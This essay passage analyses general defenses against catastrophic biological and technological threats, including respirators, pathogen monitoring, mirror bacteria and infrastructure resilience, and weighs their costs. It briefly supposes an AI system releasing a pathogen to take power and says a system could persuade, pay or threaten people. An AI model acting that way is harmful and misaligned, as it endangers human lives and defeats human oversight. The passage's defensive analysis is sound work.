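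Snyder-Beattie's own list has three categories, based on what the threat attacks. The shares are rough judgments about threats to humanity's survival.

| Target | Share of the risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | More than 95% | Pathogens can infect and kill people directly |
| Agriculture | Less than 5% | Crop diseases tend to spread slowly, and crops are diverse |
| The habitability of the Earth | Less than 1% | Physical limits make such attacks extremely difficult |

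A calculation about oxygen illustrates the reason for the last row. If all photosynthesis stopped, the atmosphere would still hold more than 1,000 years' worth of oxygen. Snyder-Beattie cites a colleague's finding that industry could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive even if every crop vanished.

The first category can be divided further by whether a pathogen reaches a person from another person or from the environment, and by whether it enters the body through the lungs, the mouth, a break in the skin or some other opening. Snyder-Beattie thinks airborne pathogens account for the vast majority of catastrophic risk, because people can sterilize water and surfaces but cannot avoid breathing. Rich countries have largely eliminated waterborne epidemics but still have respiratory pandemics.

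Because there are few openings, the list of defenses is also short. Respirators keep pathogens out of the lungs, and air filters and ultraviolet light can make buildings safe enough for people to take their respirators off. These defenses make up for some of the gaps in models based on past attacks, because a respirator works equally well whether a terrorist, a careless scientist or an AI system released the pathogen. They also leave attackers with fewer alternatives, since switching to another airborne pathogen would not get around a good filter.

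### Is the list complete?

Snyder-Beattie believes any biological threat to human survival must fall into at least one of the three categories. Mirror bacteria fit the list because they could infect both people and crops. Somebody using it in 2015 would have prepared for part of the danger without having heard of them. A genetic change that spread through the population and made people infertile would also count as an attack on human bodies, even though it killed nobody.

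The list covers where a pathogen acts but not everything that could follow, so it is less complete for indirect harm. Snyder-Beattie thinks most of the existential risk from biology is indirect. For example, a virus might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild industry, or an AI system might release one as part of an attempt to take power. The virus still has to enter human bodies, so respirators would help, but they would not stop whatever else the AI system did. An outbreak might also start a war whose weapons killed far more people than the disease.

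Some threats also fit only if the categories are stretched. An organism that destroyed fuel supplies would not infect anyone, damage crops or make the planet uninhabitable, yet people could die when transport and heating failed. Widening "habitability" to include everything people need to live would make the list complete by definition, but a category that broad would not suggest any particular defense. The list of openings into the body is more useful because anatomy limits how many there are.

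The shares also depend on the threshold. Keeping hundreds of millions of people alive on food made from natural gas would prevent extinction, but billions of others could starve. Emergency food is therefore much less reassuring at the lower threshold of 100 million deaths. Snyder-Beattie expects the shares to be fairly similar at that threshold, though with less confidence, so the argument for this has to rest mainly on the slow spread of crop diseases and the diversity of crops. If agriculture accounted for 20% of the risk, perfect protection for human bodies would still leave that 20%.

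Defenses can have gaps even when the list is complete. A pathogen with a long delay before symptoms could infect most people before they had a reason to put on a respirator. *The four pillars* therefore calls for monitoring that can detect any pathogen, mainly by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. The goal is to detect a new disease by the time 0.1% of people have been infected. If infections double every three days, half the population would be infected nine doublings, or 27 days, later.

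Sequencing machines generally rely on natural enzymes, which cannot read mirror DNA. A system meant to detect any pathogen could therefore miss mirror organisms, the example that showed why general defenses were needed. The essay suggests adding methods such as mass spectrometry and electron microscopy. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life.

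In the RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) look for weaknesses by starting with the defenses. They describe a fast pathogen that spreads before countermeasures are ready, a silent one that spreads before anyone has symptoms, and a saturating one that persists and multiplies in the environment. They then calculate what would stop each. They do not claim these three scenarios cover every threat. They also assume governments act quickly and the public cooperates, which makes it easier to judge the equipment but means the results show what the defenses could achieve rather than what they probably would.

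### Could the same be done for APM or AI?

A list for atomically precise manufacturing could use the same three targets, because its weapons would also have to harm people, their food or their environment. Dividing the first category further would help much less, because a drone or missile doesn't need an existing opening in the body, as a microbe does, and can also break through the wall of a shelter. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie similarly contrasts biological weapons with nuclear weapons, which can get through no matter how much the defender spends.

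It may be more useful to list what a nanofactory takes in and gives off. It needs instructions, materials and energy, and it produces heat. Drexler's proposal for factories that can make only certain products would control the instructions. Materials would be hard to control because the most important ones, such as carbon, are everywhere. Heat might reveal a large operation but not a small one. The list is probably close to complete because it comes from physics, but only control of the instructions looks like a strong defense, and it fails if someone removes the restriction.

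ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three pathways to AI catastrophe that other researchers have proposed. People could use AI to wage more destructive wars, AI could speed up dangerous sciences faster than governments can respond, or people could lose control of a highly capable system. These are roles that AI might play, and there may be others.

An AI system's outputs can do harm only by affecting a computer, a machine or a person, so one could try to make a list of threats more complete by starting from these three routes. Isolating important computers is a general defense for the first route, and limiting what machines can do without human approval is one for the second. There is no comparable defense for people, because they need to receive information and a system could persuade, pay or threaten them in many ways.

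One route to catastrophe can also lead to another. 80,000 Hours thinks that cyberattacks alone are unlikely to threaten human survival, but that they could give an attacker access to biological or nuclear weapons. If the weapon is a virus, it still has to pass through the air and into human lungs, so biological defenses would help even if every defense against AI failed, though they would not help against a nuclear missile.

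### Keeping power and water running

Many disasters become much deadlier when basic services fail, whatever the original cause. *Threat-agnostic resilience* (Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing power grids, water supplies and other infrastructure to keep their most important functions going through any kind of disruption. It argues against planning for one hazard at a time because failures can spread between systems. During the 2021 Texas freeze, extreme cold disrupted both the natural gas supply and the power plants, which depended on each other.

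They recommend five characteristics:

- **Modularity:** operators can separate, repair or replace parts without shutting down the whole system.
- **Distributedness:** functions are spread across many places, with no single point of failure.
- **Redundancy:** essential parts have backups.
- **Diversity:** parts differ, so one cause is less likely to disable them all.
- **Plasticity:** the system can reorganize itself as conditions change.

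Redundancy alone is not enough protection, because backups can share a flaw. Suppose a town's water pump has a 5% chance of breaking down during a crisis. With a second pump that fails independently, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if both run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw disables every copy, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.25%. Adding a third identical pump only lowers the chance of losing them all to about 1%. Running different software on the second pump would help more. Shared flaws matter even more in deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for them.

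Resilience of this kind is the best available answer to several technologies acting together, because an engineer can test a network by removing its busiest hub without specifying why the hub failed. But resilience is harder to measure than the number of backup pumps. Trump and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a network depends on its central points, but warn that such measures describe the network's structure and may not capture how it behaves during a disruption. They also warn of sunk costs and of constraining daily operations too much, and note that the design choices affect energy use and the environment.

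### What does it cost to prepare for an unknown threat?

General defenses for people can be surprisingly cheap. *The four pillars* compares types of breathing protection by their *protection factor*. A factor of 100 means the equipment lets in one particle in 100.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
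| Reusable rubber respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

The essay favors reusable rubber respirators, which can last more than ten years in storage. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear respirators that filter air in both directions with a protection factor of 100, the combined factor is 10,000. Studies suggest that protecting 12 to 45 million essential workers would keep American infrastructure running. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion.

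The essay also suggests that the United States could stockpile 30 million for less than $500 million by the end of 2027. That is under $17 each, below the range in the table, so the estimate depends on bulk buying or cheaper designs. At the table's prices, the total would be between $600 million and $2.4 billion.

An estimate of the annual rate of attacks can show whether the stockpile is worth buying, even if nobody knows which pathogen would be used. Suppose an attack would kill 1% of Americans, or about 3.4 million people, and the stockpile would save half of them. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume, the benefit would be $17 trillion. Spread over ten years, the $2 billion stockpile costs $200 million a year, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 1 in 85,000 a year. The average rate in the one-specialist scenario is much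 higher, at 0.13% a year. The stockpile would therefore be worthwhile even if there were only a 1% chance that such a weapon was possible, provided the weapon spread through the air.

Protection gets much more expensive if it has to work against every possible threat. Mirror bacteria might live in soil and dust, which can't be masked the way an infected person can, so according to the essay it is less certain that a factor of 100 would be enough outdoors. Powered respirators for 40 million workers would cost $24 billion to $100 billion. If they saved the same number of lives and lasted equally long, they would be worth buying only if the annual risk exceeded a threshold between 1 in 7,100 and 1 in 1,700, depending on the price. An attack that required them would probably kill far more people, which would lower that threshold, but the decision now depends on how likely the most extreme threats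 are.

Patel and colleagues propose monitoring for silent pathogens by reading 145 billion short pieces of genetic material a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer pieces from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. *The four pillars* estimates that an initial monitoring program would cost less than about $100 million a year. A country would have to pay this every year, perhaps for decades, without finding anything.

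Snyder-Beattie now thinks that respirators and good filters could protect a household from mirror bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues concluded that no countermeasure could be deployed widely enough to stop the bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems. Both can be right, because even the most expensive equipment protects only the people using it, not forests or crops. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises policymakers to treat countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies" and to start early on laws and treaties that take a long time to establish. Those laws have to name mirror life, so for this threat a government needs to know exactly what it is trying to prevent.
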